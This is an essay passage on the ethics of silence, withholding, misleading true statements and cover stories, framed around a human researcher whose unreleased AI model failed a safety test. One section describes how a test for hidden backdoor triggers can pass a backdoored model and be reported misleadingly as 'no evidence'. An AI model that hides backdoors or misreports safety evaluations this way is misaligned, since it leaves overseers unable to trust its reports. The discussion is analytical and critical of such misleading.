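Suppose 20 percent of tests of this kind go badly, and the company never reports a bad result but reports good ones half the time. Out of 100 tests, it is silent about all 20 that go badly and 40 of the 80 that go well, so 20 of the 60 unreported results are bad. A journalist who knows how the company behaves and hears nothing should raise her estimate of the chance of a bad result from 20 percent to one third. In the formula, that is (1 × 0.2) ÷ (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8).

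A second journalist thinks the company reports bad results 95 percent of the time, perhaps because she assumes the law requires it. She is right that it reports half of its good results. Out of 100 tests, she expects silence after one of the 20 bad results and 40 of the 80 good ones. When she hears nothing, she puts the chance of a bad result at 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent.

A different company might never comment on any test. It would stay silent after all 20 bad results and all 80 good ones, so a journalist who knew this would learn nothing from the silence and would still put the chance of a bad result at 20 percent.

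| What the journalist believes about the company | Silent after bad results | Silent after good results | Her estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never reports bad results and reports half of the good ones | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 33% |
| It reports 95% of bad results and half of the good ones | 1 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 2.4% |
| It never comments | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% |

The company's silence left the second journalist with a less accurate picture than she had before she asked. It should have made her more worried, but it reassured her. She did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong about the company's policy. In general, silence reassures a listener if she thinks the speaker is more likely to announce bad news than good news, and worries her if she thinks the opposite.

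A listener can make this mistake without anyone deceiving her, since the company's staff may not know what she assumes about them. But suppose a press officer advises them, "Say nothing. They'll think we would have told them if it were serious." The company would then be deliberately using the journalist's error to give her a false belief. Silence that misleads a listener because she is wrong about the speaker's policy becomes deceptive when the speaker relies on her error.

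The second journalist won't easily discover her mistake by watching the company. She expects it to announce a bad result after 19 percent of its tests, which is 95 percent of 20 percent. If the tests are independent, she would expect to hear of no bad results in ten tests about 12 percent of the time, so that would hardly make her suspicious. After 20 tests the figure would be about 1.5 percent, and she might begin to wonder.

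### In the dark by degrees

Fallis defines keeping someone in the dark about a fact as intentionally causing her not to have a true belief about it. Suppose the test did go badly, and three journalists put the chance of that at 33 percent, 20 percent and 2.4 percent. None of them believes that it went badly. If people can only believe something or not believe it, all three are equally in the dark.

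Fallis extends his analysis to credences, or degrees of belief, which let us distinguish the three journalists. How much each has lost depends on the point of comparison. If the company had told them the result, all three would have been nearly certain that it was bad. All three are less certain than that, and the one at 2.4 percent is furthest from the truth. Only that journalist is worse off than before she asked.

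Comparing people's beliefs with what they thought before comes closer to the ordinary difference between withholding and deceiving, but it misses some cases. A journalist might think that a company never comments, when it actually stays silent mainly after bad results. Her estimate of the chance of a bad result would stay at 20 percent when the silence should have raised it. She would be no worse off than before, but her false belief about the policy would have stopped her from learning from the silence.

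Fallis's definition also requires the silent person to cause the ignorance. Anyone who knew about the bad result could have told the journalist, including a visitor who saw it on a screen. We wouldn't normally say that the visitor caused the journalist's ignorance, but we would say that the press officer did, because the journalist had asked her and expected an answer. Expectations therefore seem to affect which silences count as causes, as well as what listeners conclude from silence.

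### Why silence should be bad news

Augustine considered a case in which silence reveals the truth. A dangerously ill man asks a visitor whether his son is alive. The son is dead, and the news might kill the father. If the visitor says nothing, the father will conclude that his son is dead, because he can see that the visitor is afraid to tell him and unwilling to lie. In the 1940s a Soviet physicist made a similar inference when American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

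In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this reasoning into a general result called unraveling. Suppose a safety test gives every product a score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. Companies can prove their scores for free or stay silent, but they can't lie. Each wants buyers to think its score is as high as possible.

If every company stayed silent, buyers would guess the average, which is 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would do better by disclosing, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent company has a 1, a 2 or a 3, and they guess 2, so companies with a 3 disclose too. The companies still silent have a 1 or a 2, so buyers guess 1.5, and companies with a 2 disclose as well. Only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing. Fully rational buyers therefore treat any silent company as if it had the worst score, and no company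 can deceive them by withholding its result.

This depends on buyers knowing that each company has a score to disclose. Suppose instead that half of the companies never ran the test, and that their products are no better or worse on average than the others. Buyers can't tell an untested company from one that is hiding a bad score. Companies that scored 3 or higher still disclose, but those that scored 1 or 2 stay silent, and buyers' best guess for a silent company's product is about 2.6. This benefits the worst companies. It leaves buyers uncertain but doesn't deceive them, because they know how companies behave and their guess is right on average.

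A journalist who asks about an unreleased model may not know which tests exist, and the researcher's contract may forbid discussing any results, good or bad. If the journalist treated every refusal as proof of a disaster, she would often be wrong.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in the laboratory whether people reason as the theory predicts. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. A buyer would make this mistake with the scores above if she took silence to mean a 3 when it meant a 1.

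How much senders withheld in the experiment was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were right. Many senders seem to have kept quiet because they expected receivers to be too trusting. The rules of the game allowed them to withhold information, so this doesn't make them dishonest people. But a press officer who stays silent because they expect journalists to make the same mistake has the intention that turns withholding into deception.

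Readers outside the laboratory may do worse than the receivers did. Newspaper readers often don't know that a company has something to disclose, as players in a game like this do. They also seldom find out what a silent company was withholding, so they rarely get the feedback that might make them more skeptical. A VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Companies could also help by telling people when they report results and when they don't.

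### The researcher's first three answers

The researcher whose model failed its safety test could have answered the journalist's question in six ways. In the first three, the researcher withholds the failure without saying anything false about it.

The first is "I don't discuss unreleased models", which the researcher says every time, whatever the news. A journalist who knows this has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again. The answer also gives her the policy, which is the one thing she needs to interpret it correctly. She might still reason that a company would surely say something about a very serious failure, and feel reassured. But the researcher has given her no reason to think so and isn't relying on her thinking it, so the researcher is withholding information without deceiving her. Governments try to do the same when they "neither confirm nor deny" a report.

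The drawback of this policy is that the researcher also has to keep quiet about good results, which her company would love to publicize. If she makes an exception for one of them, people will take her next refusal to comment as a sign of bad news.

She makes that exception every time in the second answer, where she announces good results and declines to comment on bad ones, so a refusal means that the test failed. A journalist who has followed her long enough will work this out, and the researcher will have given away her secret just as Augustine's visitor did. But a journalist who takes the refusal as routine will still put the chance of failure at 20 percent, when they should be certain of it.

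Whether the researcher deceives this second journalist depends on what she is trying to do. If she simply enjoys sharing good news and has never thought about what her refusals imply, she misleads the journalist by accident. If she is counting on the journalist to think that she always refuses, she is deceiving the journalist about her policy to hide the result. This does less damage than a false denial, since the journalist at least knows that she didn't get an answer. But if the researcher refuses selectively and says "I don't discuss unreleased models", she is lying, because she is describing a habit she doesn't have. "No comment" would be true whatever she does on other days.

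In the third answer, the researcher refers the journalist to a public report that lists the tests the model passed and leaves out the one it failed. Readers usually expect a list of test results to include failures, so the journalist is likely to reason like the second journalist in the Bayesian example and become more confident that nothing went wrong. If the researcher chose the report to have that effect, she is deceiving the journalist in the way Carson's condition describes. She could avoid this by saying that the report covers only the results the company decided to publish. Without that warning, the report is also a half-truth, because both what it contains and what it omits mislead the journalist.

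### Mistakes that someone else made

People often hold false beliefs that the silent person had no part in causing. Suppose another newspaper reports that the model passed all its tests. The researcher had nothing to do with the article, but she reads it and knows the claim is false.

Under Chisholm and Feehan's classification, the researcher deceives the article's readers by omission if she lets them keep their false belief. Carson's and Mahon's definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, are narrower because they require her to intentionally cause the readers to keep it. It is hard to see how she does that by not writing to the editor, since the readers never expected to hear from her.

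She could still have a duty to correct the mistake. Mahon says it may be wrong not to tell a stranger on a plane about a suspicious-looking mole, although someone who says nothing is only being reticent. The stranger might need treatment, and a few words could lead him to get it. Similarly, the danger of a false belief can be a reason to correct it, whoever caused it and whether or not silence would be deceptive.

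The forum post *Lies by Omission* describes a harder case. Bob doesn't want his wife, Alice, to know his bank credentials, though he knows she would insist on having them. In one version, he lies and tells her that the bank identifies him by his fingerprint. In another, Alice sees him unlock his phone and wrongly assumes that his bank works the same way. Bob notices her mistake and takes advantage of it. According to the post, Bob does essentially the same thing in both versions, but in the second he was lucky and didn't need to lie. The post does not say that either is morally wrong, or that Bob has to correct Alice.

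The comparison is right that Bob wants Alice to go on believing something false whether he lies or keeps quiet, but it leaves out how he achieves this. If he lies, he uses her trust in his word to give her the false belief, whereas if he only keeps quiet, she formed it herself from what she saw. Still, because they are married, she would probably expect him to tell her if he knew she was wrong about something she cared about. Her mistake lasts partly because he says nothing, which makes his silence much closer to a lie than a stranger's would be.

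A commenter on the post suggested looking at what Alice believed beforehand. If she knows that she doesn't know Bob's bank details, his silence leaves that accurate belief in place. If she firmly believes that her partner is faithful, and he isn't, his silence leaves her with a belief that he knows is false. Another commenter replied that this would make far too many things deceptive. If nearly everyone who uses a certain political term is a Democrat, a Republican who uses it will lead listeners to guess wrongly about his politics, though he has only chosen a word. The original poster asked in reply whether it would matter if he wanted them to think he was a Democrat, perhaps to get invited to a party. It does seem to matter, because he would then be relying on their mistake, even though they make the same guess either way.

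For the researcher, a policy about corrections works much like a policy about comments. If her company objects only to stories that are too harsh, readers may come to think that any story it leaves alone is accurate. Its silence about the false article would then help sustain the false belief. A company that never comments on stories about unreleased models gives readers no reason to take its silence as confirmation. Correcting the article could also reveal the secret, because anyone who read "The report that our model passed every test is wrong" would know that the model had failed at least one.

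The researcher can therefore usually leave the article uncorrected, but she shouldn't imply that its false claim is true. If a journalist asks, "Now that your model has passed its tests, when will you release it?" and she answers "In March", the journalist would reasonably take that as confirmation that the model passed. She can instead say that she doesn't discuss unreleased models, and that this includes whether the article was right.

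She can't keep the failure from a colleague who has read the same article and is about to connect the model to more of the company's systems. He will rely on the false result, and he can reasonably expect anyone on the safety team who knows it is false to stop him. Her contract forbids her to tell outsiders about the failure, but he works for the company, so she can tell him.

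## True statements that mislead

If a journalist asks whether testing has turned up anything serious, a researcher who knows that an unreleased model failed a test could reply, "The model we released passed every test." The reply is true, but the journalist will probably conclude that nothing serious has gone wrong.

### How the listener fills the gap

Grice's account of conversation explains where the journalist's belief comes from. She assumes that the researcher is cooperating, so she expects a relevant and sufficiently informative answer. When the words alone fall short of that, she looks for an implicature that would fill the gap. She could reason like this:

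1. The researcher says the released model passed every test.
2. Taken literally, that doesn't answer my question, which was about testing in general.
3. She seems to be trying to answer it.
4. If she knew of a serious failure in another model, a helpful answer would mention it, or at least warn me that there were things she couldn't discuss.
5. She did neither, so she must mean that testing has turned up nothing serious.

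Few journalists would spell this out to themselves. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler uses such steps to reconstruct why a listener's understanding of the speaker is justified, and makes no claim about what the listener actually thinks. The speaker only has to look cooperative.

In Berstler's main example, Judith tells her brother Quentin that his disgusting cake is the best dessert she has had all week. This is true because the only other dessert was a horribly burned baking experiment. Quentin hears a compliment, but if they had both known about the burned dessert, he could have taken the same words as an insult. Implicatures like this one depend on the context, and a speaker can usually cancel them without contradicting herself. If the researcher had added "but I can't talk about the others", her first sentence would still have been true, and the journalist would have had no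 reason to conclude anything about unreleased models.

### "We found no evidence"

Written reports can mislead in the same way. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a model has a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it behave dangerously. The team gives the model 100 ordinary prompts, none containing such a phrase, and it behaves well every time. The team then reports, "We found no evidence of hidden triggers." This is true, but it would be just as true if the team had run no tests at all.

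Readers assume that researchers wouldn't mention a search that could not have found anything, or would at least disclose that limitation. They therefore take the sentence to mean that the model probably has no hidden trigger. But a model with a trigger would have passed just as easily as one without, so the result should not change anyone's estimate of whether the model has one.

A report that testing found "no evidence" of a fault can be true and still mislead, because readers can't tell from that statement alone how rare a fault the team could have caught. If a fault appears at random in one of every 20 answers, the chance that 100 prompts will reveal it at least once is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. If it appears in one of every 1,000 answers, the chance is only 9.5 percent. A hundred clean answers are therefore strong evidence against common faults but only weak evidence against rare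 ones.

The team may not have meant to mislead anyone. The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, calls it negligent misleading when someone makes a claim likely to mislead without taking enough care to prevent this. Her example is Fred, a public health official who knows that COVID-19 tests are scarce. He announces, truthfully, that confirmed cases are falling, and doesn't consider that many people will think the disease is retreating. Fred didn't mean to deceive anyone, but he did his job badly. Saul expects more of him than of a bartender chatting with a friend, who might not be negligent even if he repeated a false claim he hadn't checked. A safety team is in Fred's position, because few of its readers know enough to ask what the prompts could have detected.

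A team might explain the limits of its test in full, only for a press office to quote just the sentence about finding no evidence. Saul calls this third-party misuse. Her real example concerns Benford's law, which describes how often each digit turns up in certain sets of numbers. In 2006 Walter Mebane, an expert on the law, wrote that a test based on it was worth taking seriously as a way to detect election fraud. After the 2020 US election, conspiracy theorists applied the law to the first digits of precinct vote totals, where it doesn't hold. A week after the election, Mebane published a new paper saying that those digits "are not useful for trying to diagnose election frauds". Saul thinks that statisticians' responsibilities go beyond making true claims, and that they sometimes need to intervene. An evaluator whose caveats were cut from a press release hasn't misled anyone, but she is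 one of the few people who can tell readers what is missing.

### Is it better than lying?

Most philosophers who have written about the question think that lying is worse than misleading with the truth. They mean that, other things being equal, there is always one more reason not to lie than not to mislead, not that misleading is harmless.

Some of them base this on the listener's share of responsibility. In a 1997 paper that Berstler quotes, Jonathan Adler described an idea he found in Kant, that each of us is a rational being and "fully responsible for the inference he draws". Elizabeth Fricker makes a similar point about giving one's word. On this view, the researcher gives her word that the released model passed, and the journalist is responsible for any conclusion she draws about other models. The true statement also gives the journalist some protection that a lie would not. She can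 check her notes, see the words "the model we released", and ask about the other models. If the researcher had simply said "No", studying the wording would not have helped.

Berstler replies that the journalist correctly understood what the researcher meant, which was that nothing serious had happened. Her mistake was to trust the researcher, which is also the mistake people make when they believe a lie. Webber (2023) goes further, discussing someone who knows who broke a window but gives a true answer suggesting that he doesn't. Webber says the questioner *should* form the false belief unless she has some reason for suspicion.

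A victim's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce the deceiver's. Berstler imagines Pam, who runs a dangerous building site and covers it with warning signs. If Gertrude ignores the signs and breaks her leg, that is Gertrude's responsibility. But suppose Pam knows that Gertrude always does the opposite of what she is told, and set up the site and the signs to lure her in. Gertrude is still partly to blame, but Pam has also done wrong. Similarly, a researcher who chooses her words because she expects a journalist to draw the wrong conclusion can't excuse herself on the grounds that the journalist was responsible for drawing it.

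### Berstler's argument from language

Berstler still thinks lying is worse, but for a different reason. She uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of meaning, in which words mean what they do because of two conventions. Speakers assert a sentence only if they believe what it means (Truthfulness), and listeners believe what speakers assert unless they have a reason not to (Trust). For example, the word "passed" means *passed* partly because people who say it generally believe that something passed.

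Everyone who uses a language benefits from these conventions, and Berstler argues that they therefore owe it to one another to keep them. She compares language to a department's weekly tea, where members take turns bringing snacks. Someone who eats every week and never brings anything treats the others unfairly, even if there is always plenty to eat. A liar likewise relies on everyone else's truthfulness to give her words meaning, but isn't truthful herself. The researcher who says that the released model passed has kept the conventions, because none of them connects that sentence with the claim that the other models passed too. The journalist had to infer that claim from the context.

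Berstler's argument resembles Bok's argument that a liar is a free rider, but Bok would not have excused the misleading researcher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defined a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated", so her presumption against lying also covers true statements made to deceive. Berstler's argument is narrower because it concerns what keeps words meaningful, and this kind of implicature doesn't contribute to that.

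In a reply in the journal *Ethics*, Viebahn objects that Berstler's account may not fit people's intuitions, that some lies aren't unfair in the way she describes, and that fairness is not the only moral difference between lying and misleading. Berstler also accepts the odd consequence that anyone who deliberately changes what words mean, for instance by introducing scientific jargon, breaks the same conventions and so does something slightly unfair. If lying is unfair in the same way as coining a technical term, that unfairness can't be most of what is wrong with lying. Berstler calls the unfairness a "light" wrong compared with taking a life. So even if her argument succeeds, a researcher who misleads avoids only a small part of what would have been wrong with lying.

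Credibility may matter more for researchers. In *Liar!*, Webber (2013) argues that society has good reason to condemn lying more strongly than misleading because it does more damage to the speaker's credibility. People can still trust that someone who only misleads believes what she asserts, but they can't trust a liar at all. Berstler doubts that one person's lost credibility makes much difference in a language community of millions. She allows for exceptions where the speaker has highly specialized scientific knowledge or is the only witness to something important, and both can easily be true of a safety researcher.

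Still, outsiders can't easily use what credibility a misleading researcher has left. Once people know that she chooses her words to mislead, they can rely only on the literal meaning of what she says. They would have to ask which model she meant, what she counts as a test, and what score counts as passing, which another evaluator might manage but a newspaper reader could not.

### The case for "just go ahead and lie"

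Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone with a true statement is generally just as bad as lying. She therefore thinks that someone who feels she has to deceive might as well lie, except in certain very special contexts.

Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, reconstructs Saul's argument that lying is not in itself worse than misleading. If lying were worse, the difference would have to lie in the outcome, the motive or the method. Whether the researcher lies by saying "No" or misleads by talking about the released model, the journalist ends up with the same false belief and the researcher has the same motive. Only the method differs, and Saul compares it to the choice of weapon in an attack. We judge violence by factors such as whether it was in self-defense, not by whether someone used a knife or a gun.

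One of her cases is hard to argue with. In Berstler's version, Frank is so allergic to peanuts that even a trace of peanut oil could kill him. His partner Miranda wants him dead and has cooked his dessert in peanut oil. When he asks whether it is safe, she answers, "There aren't any peanuts in it." Her answer is true, but nobody thinks better of her for it. Berstler replies that a lie would still have been slightly worse, but that the difference is too small to notice next to a murder. That may be right, but it again makes the difference very small.

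Barber agrees with Saul that the difference between lying and misleading is trivial, but he points out that methods sometimes matter. For example, I should ask for your bicycle instead of taking it in the night, even if the outcome would be the same. He thinks the important category is dishonesty, which he defines as expressing something one doesn't believe, whether or not one says it. On this view, the researcher is dishonest whether she says "No" or talks about the released model, because either way she expresses to the journalist that nothing serious has happened. Kant would deceive his neighbors by packing his luggage, but he wouldn't be dishonest in Barber's sense, because he wouldn't be expressing anything to them.

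Others reject the traditional ranking. Rees (2014) argues in *Better lie!* that lying is generally better than misleading, because someone who misleads takes advantage of the listener's willingness to work out what she means as well as to believe what she says. Berstler replies that people also believe lies partly because they think the speaker is cooperating with them. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, sees no conceptual, empirical or moral reason to distinguish lying from misleading.

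The argument for parity is more convincing in the researcher's case. The false belief and the researcher's intention to create it harm the journalist, and both are the same whether the researcher lies or says something true but misleading. The opposing arguments concern what the researcher owes to other English speakers, or how far people can trust her next time. These considerations matter, but they don't make it acceptable to give the journalist the false belief.

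Devotion to literal truth can become absurd. In her post *Jennifer Saul's "Lying, Misleading, and What is Said"* (Zeringue, 2012), Saul mentions the Jesuit doctrine of equivocation, which held that a priest could truthfully say "I am not a priest" as long as he silently added "of Apollo".

### Keeping a way out

Some people avoid lying because they think it is wrong, and others because they want to be able to defend themselves later. If the failed test becomes public, the researcher can tell the journalist, "I only ever said that the released model passed." Berstler distinguishes between plausible deniability, where the listener can't be sure what the speaker meant, and implausible deniability, where everyone knows what the speaker meant but she denies it anyway. The researcher's denial is probably the implausible kind, since she was answering a question about whether anything serious had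 happened. It could still help her if she has to satisfy an employer or a lawyer instead of the journalist.

A researcher who avoids lies *only* for this reason loses most of the moral advantage that avoiding them might have had. She can't claim to respect the journalist's ability to draw her own conclusions, because she is counting on the journalist to draw a false one. If her literal statements remain reliable, that is because she wants to keep using them to mislead. On Berstler's account, she keeps the small advantage of not having broken the convention of Truthfulness, whatever her motive. But she has also made the deception harder to prove. The journalist can't simply report that the researcher lied, and her editor may decide the story is too complicated to run.

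Her plan could not easily pass Bok's publicity test either. The defense "I worded it so that I could deny it afterward" shows how the wording benefits her, but it gives the people she misled no reason to accept what she did.

If she had blurted out the remark about the released model because she was nervous and couldn't bring herself to lie, we might think better of her, but the journalist would be just as badly informed.

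### What speakers and listeners think

Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead people *paltering*. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) examined it in two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly on negotiation. In one pilot study, they surveyed 184 executives taking a negotiation course. Of these, 52 percent said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 percent said the same about making false statements. Nearly a third considered their palters honest, while 5 percent considered their lies honest.

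In an online experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could choose between telling the truth and lying, and others between telling the truth and paltering by saying that the car had started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Of those who could palter, 71 percent did, compared with 55 percent of those who could lie, even though lying gave a better chance of winning a $1 bonus (80 percent instead of 60). People seem willing to give up some money to avoid saying something false.

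The researchers then studied how paltering affects the listener. They had 80 students play the owner of a piece of land, each negotiating face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the experimenters. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but over $60 million for commercial use. The students asked whether the buyer planned commercial development. Every buyer did, but only some admitted it. Others said they planned to build housing, and others paltered, with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The students later learned the truth.

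| | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who believed the land was for commercial use | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Average lowest price sellers would accept | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Buyer's honesty, rated by sellers who knew the truth (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Change in willingness to negotiate with the buyer again, after learning the truth (7-point scale) | −0.3 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

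The palter worked almost as well as the lie and harmed the buyer almost as much when the truth came out. These small differences were not statistically significant, though with fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Rogers and colleagues got a similar result in an online version with 155 participants, who rated the palter and the lie about equally unethical.

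In another online experiment, 98 pairs negotiated over the same kind of land, and the experimenters told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. The buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, but their sellers, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. The instructions may explain part of that gap, since people can feel less dishonest when an experimenter has told them what to do. But 20 percent of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway.

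Paltering did not clearly increase buyers' earnings in that experiment. Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more when they reached a deal, but 15 percent of them failed to reach one, compared with 2 percent of the others. With failed negotiations included, the two groups earned about the same.

In the final experiment, participants judged palters less ethical when they came in reply to a direct question than when the speaker volunteered them. The researcher was replying to a direct question when she made her remark about the released model. She might think she was fairly honest, but the journalist is unlikely to agree when she learns about the other model.

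Journals have since retracted other papers by one of the study's authors, Francesca Gino, over concerns about their data. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of Gino's four co-authors say that the only data she helped collect for this study came from the survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. The figures for how often executives palter therefore deserve more caution than the experimental results.

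Newer studies have asked whether people consider false implicatures to be lies. Berstler cites preliminary work by Benjamin Weissman and Marina Terkourafi (2019), in which some people did, at least when the implicature was highly conventional. If Josh ate three cupcakes, "Josh ate two cupcakes" is literally true, but nearly everyone would take it to mean exactly two, and participants tended to call it a lie. Reins and Wiegmann (2021) also found signs that ordinary people distinguish lying from misleading less sharply than philosophers do. If a model failed five tests and a report said it failed two, most readers would probably consider that a lie, even though it is literally true.

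Leth argues that survey evidence is irrelevant to whether there are good reasons to distinguish lying from misleading. That seems right about the moral question, since a majority can be wrong about it. But surveys can test philosophers' claims about "our" intuitions and help predict how people will react when they discover that someone has misled them.

### Witnesses and companies

American law treats misleading truths differently depending on who is speaking and where. Samuel Bronston's film company went into bankruptcy proceedings, and at a hearing in 1966 a lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks. He truthfully said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and moved more than $180,000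 through it. A jury convicted him of perjury.

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. The justices accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably take his answer to mean that he had never had a personal account. They explained why much as Grice did. Competent witnesses usually give relevant answers, so a questioner will look for a relevant meaning in what they say. But the perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he does not believe, and Bronston had believed everything he stated.

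The Court also had practical reasons for drawing the line there. A lawyer can respond to an evasive answer with another question, and it is the lawyer's job to notice when one is needed. Nervous witnesses often give answers that don't quite fit the question, and juries would have to guess which of them meant to mislead. If a clumsy answer could send someone to prison, fewer people would be willing to testify. According to Barber, Saul accepts a similar exception to her own view, because she thinks lying under oath can be worse than misleading under oath.

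The Court's rule doesn't protect every answer that a logician would call true. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, said five. The Supreme Court doubted that this was even "technically true", because it answers the question and the lawyer would have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The lawyer questioning Bronston could have noticed that "The company had an account" didn't answer the question, which was about Bronston himself.

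Companies that sell securities have to meet a different standard. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5(b) forbids them to make untrue statements of material fact, or to leave out facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether the rule also covers saying nothing at all. Macquarie owned a business that stored a fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5 percent limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, its share price fell 41 percent. An investor sued, arguing that another regulation had required Macquarie to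 disclose the risk.

The Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if the company had a duty to disclose the information. It defined a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. A half-truth does violate the rule if what it leaves out is material. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, quoted by Courthouse News, compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

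One reason for this was that the rule refers to "statements made", and a company that says nothing has made none. The Court also did not want to turn a rule against fraud into a general duty of disclosure. Another law already makes companies liable for omitting required facts from the documents they file to register securities for sale, and the Commission can still enforce its own disclosure rules. Later that year, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* (2024), rejected the investor's claims about pure omissions under the rule but let its claims about half-truths go ahead.

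Bronston's answer about his company's account could well have been a half-truth in a document for investors. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in his case that the law of fraud is stricter about misleading truths because the person making the statements usually chooses and arranges them. In court, lawyers and judges largely control what information witnesses give, while investors reading a company's documents cannot cross-examine anyone.

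A newspaper interview is somewhere between the two. The journalist can ask another question, and the words "the model we released" should alert her, just as "the company" should have alerted Bronston's questioner. But she can't compel an answer, and she may not know that another model exists. The researcher, unlike a witness, can decline to answer, so she has less excuse for a misleading reply.

Readers of a safety report are much more like investors than like lawyers questioning a witness. The team chose the test, the results to include and the words to describe them, and most readers can't question anyone about those choices. The standard for half-truths therefore suits the report better than the one for perjury. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk likewise covers more than false statements. If a team writes "We found no evidence of hidden triggers" but its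 prompts could not have set one off, it should say that too.

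## Cover stories and false denials in classified work

A cover story protects a secret by taking away the listener's reason to keep asking. If a researcher tells a journalist "I don't discuss unreleased models," the journalist can still ask someone else, look for documents, or try again next month. If the researcher falsely blames a hardware fault for delaying the testing, the journalist has an answer and will probably move on to another story. Governments have long used cover stories this way, and the United States has written rules about them.

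### How a cover story works on the listener

Refusing to answer does little to protect a secret from someone who already has a clue. Suppose the journalist knows that the new model is late, and that 20 percent of models fail this kind of test. Suppose also that 90 percent of the models that fail come out late, as do 10 percent of those that pass. Out of 100 models, 18 fail and are late, and 8 pass and are late. She should therefore put the chance that the new model failed at 18 in 26, or 69 percent.

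A refusal that the researcher always gives doesn't change the journalist's estimate. Telling her about a hardware fault serious enough to delay any model would lower it, because the fault alone would explain the delay. If such faults are no more common when models fail, the delay is no longer evidence about the test, and her estimate returns to 20 percent. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Her estimate may fall below 20 percent, because she asked whether testing had found anything serious and may take the fault as the whole answer.

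| What the researcher says about the late model | Estimated chance of failure if the journalist trusts her | If the journalist doesn't trust her |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't discuss unreleased models" (her reply every time) | 69% | 69% |
| "Testing was delayed by a hardware fault" | 20% or less | 69% or more |
| "No" | Close to 0% | 69% or more |

A refusal to comment works equally well on a journalist who thinks the researcher is a liar, because she can check old interviews and see that the researcher always refuses. A cover story works only if she believes it. If she realizes it is false, she will probably become more suspicious, since people seldom invent explanations when they have nothing to hide.

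The story also has to stay believable. Someone may ask when the fault happened, who repaired it, and whether it affected other models. The researcher then has to invent more details, and her colleagues have to avoid contradicting them.

### The Pentagon's rules

The US Department of Defense runs special access programs, which have tighter security than other work at the same level of classification. The department's 1995 security supplement for contractors, *DoD 5220.22-M-Sup 1*, divides them into acknowledged programs, whose existence may be public knowledge though their details are classified, and unacknowledged programs, whose existence is secret from anyone without authorization.

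An earlier draft, the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Supplement to the National Industrial Security Program Manual* (1992), allowed cover stories for unacknowledged programs. The stories had to be "believable" and could not reveal the true nature of the contract, and the program's security officer had to approve them before anyone spread them. Their purpose was to protect the program from "individuals who do not have a need to know", a group that includes most of the contractor's own employees as well as foreign spies.

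The draft also described smaller measures. Staff would answer certain telephones with "Hello" or "Good morning" and never give the company's name. The lines would be in an individual's name, and the bills would go to a home address or an untraceable post office box. Saying "Hello" withholds the company's name without suggesting anything false, but the billing arrangement makes a defense contractor look like a private customer. That is closer to Kant's example of packing a bag to mislead the neighbors.

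*Cover Stories*, published in a 1992 Federation of American Scientists bulletin on government secrecy, objected that the policy cast doubt on every public statement the department made. The bulletin also reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, instead advised its contractors to answer questions about the agency's activities with "no comment" and then tell a security officer about the inquiry.

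The final 1995 supplement kept the distinction between acknowledged and unacknowledged programs, but the draft's clause about cover stories doesn't appear in its definitions or its chapters on general requirements, training and operations security. The clause is therefore evidence of what officials were willing to write in a draft, but not evidence that contractors were bound by it.

Official permission came later, in guidance that the Department of Defense (2004) issued for all its special access programs. The guidance defined an "unacknowledged program" as one whose name is known but whose true purpose is not, and it allowed such a program to use a cover story describing "plausible, but fictitious objectives and content". People who know a program's name may ask what it is for, which may be why the guidance allowed cover stories in this case. It also listed "cover techniques" among the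 security measures that a program might require.

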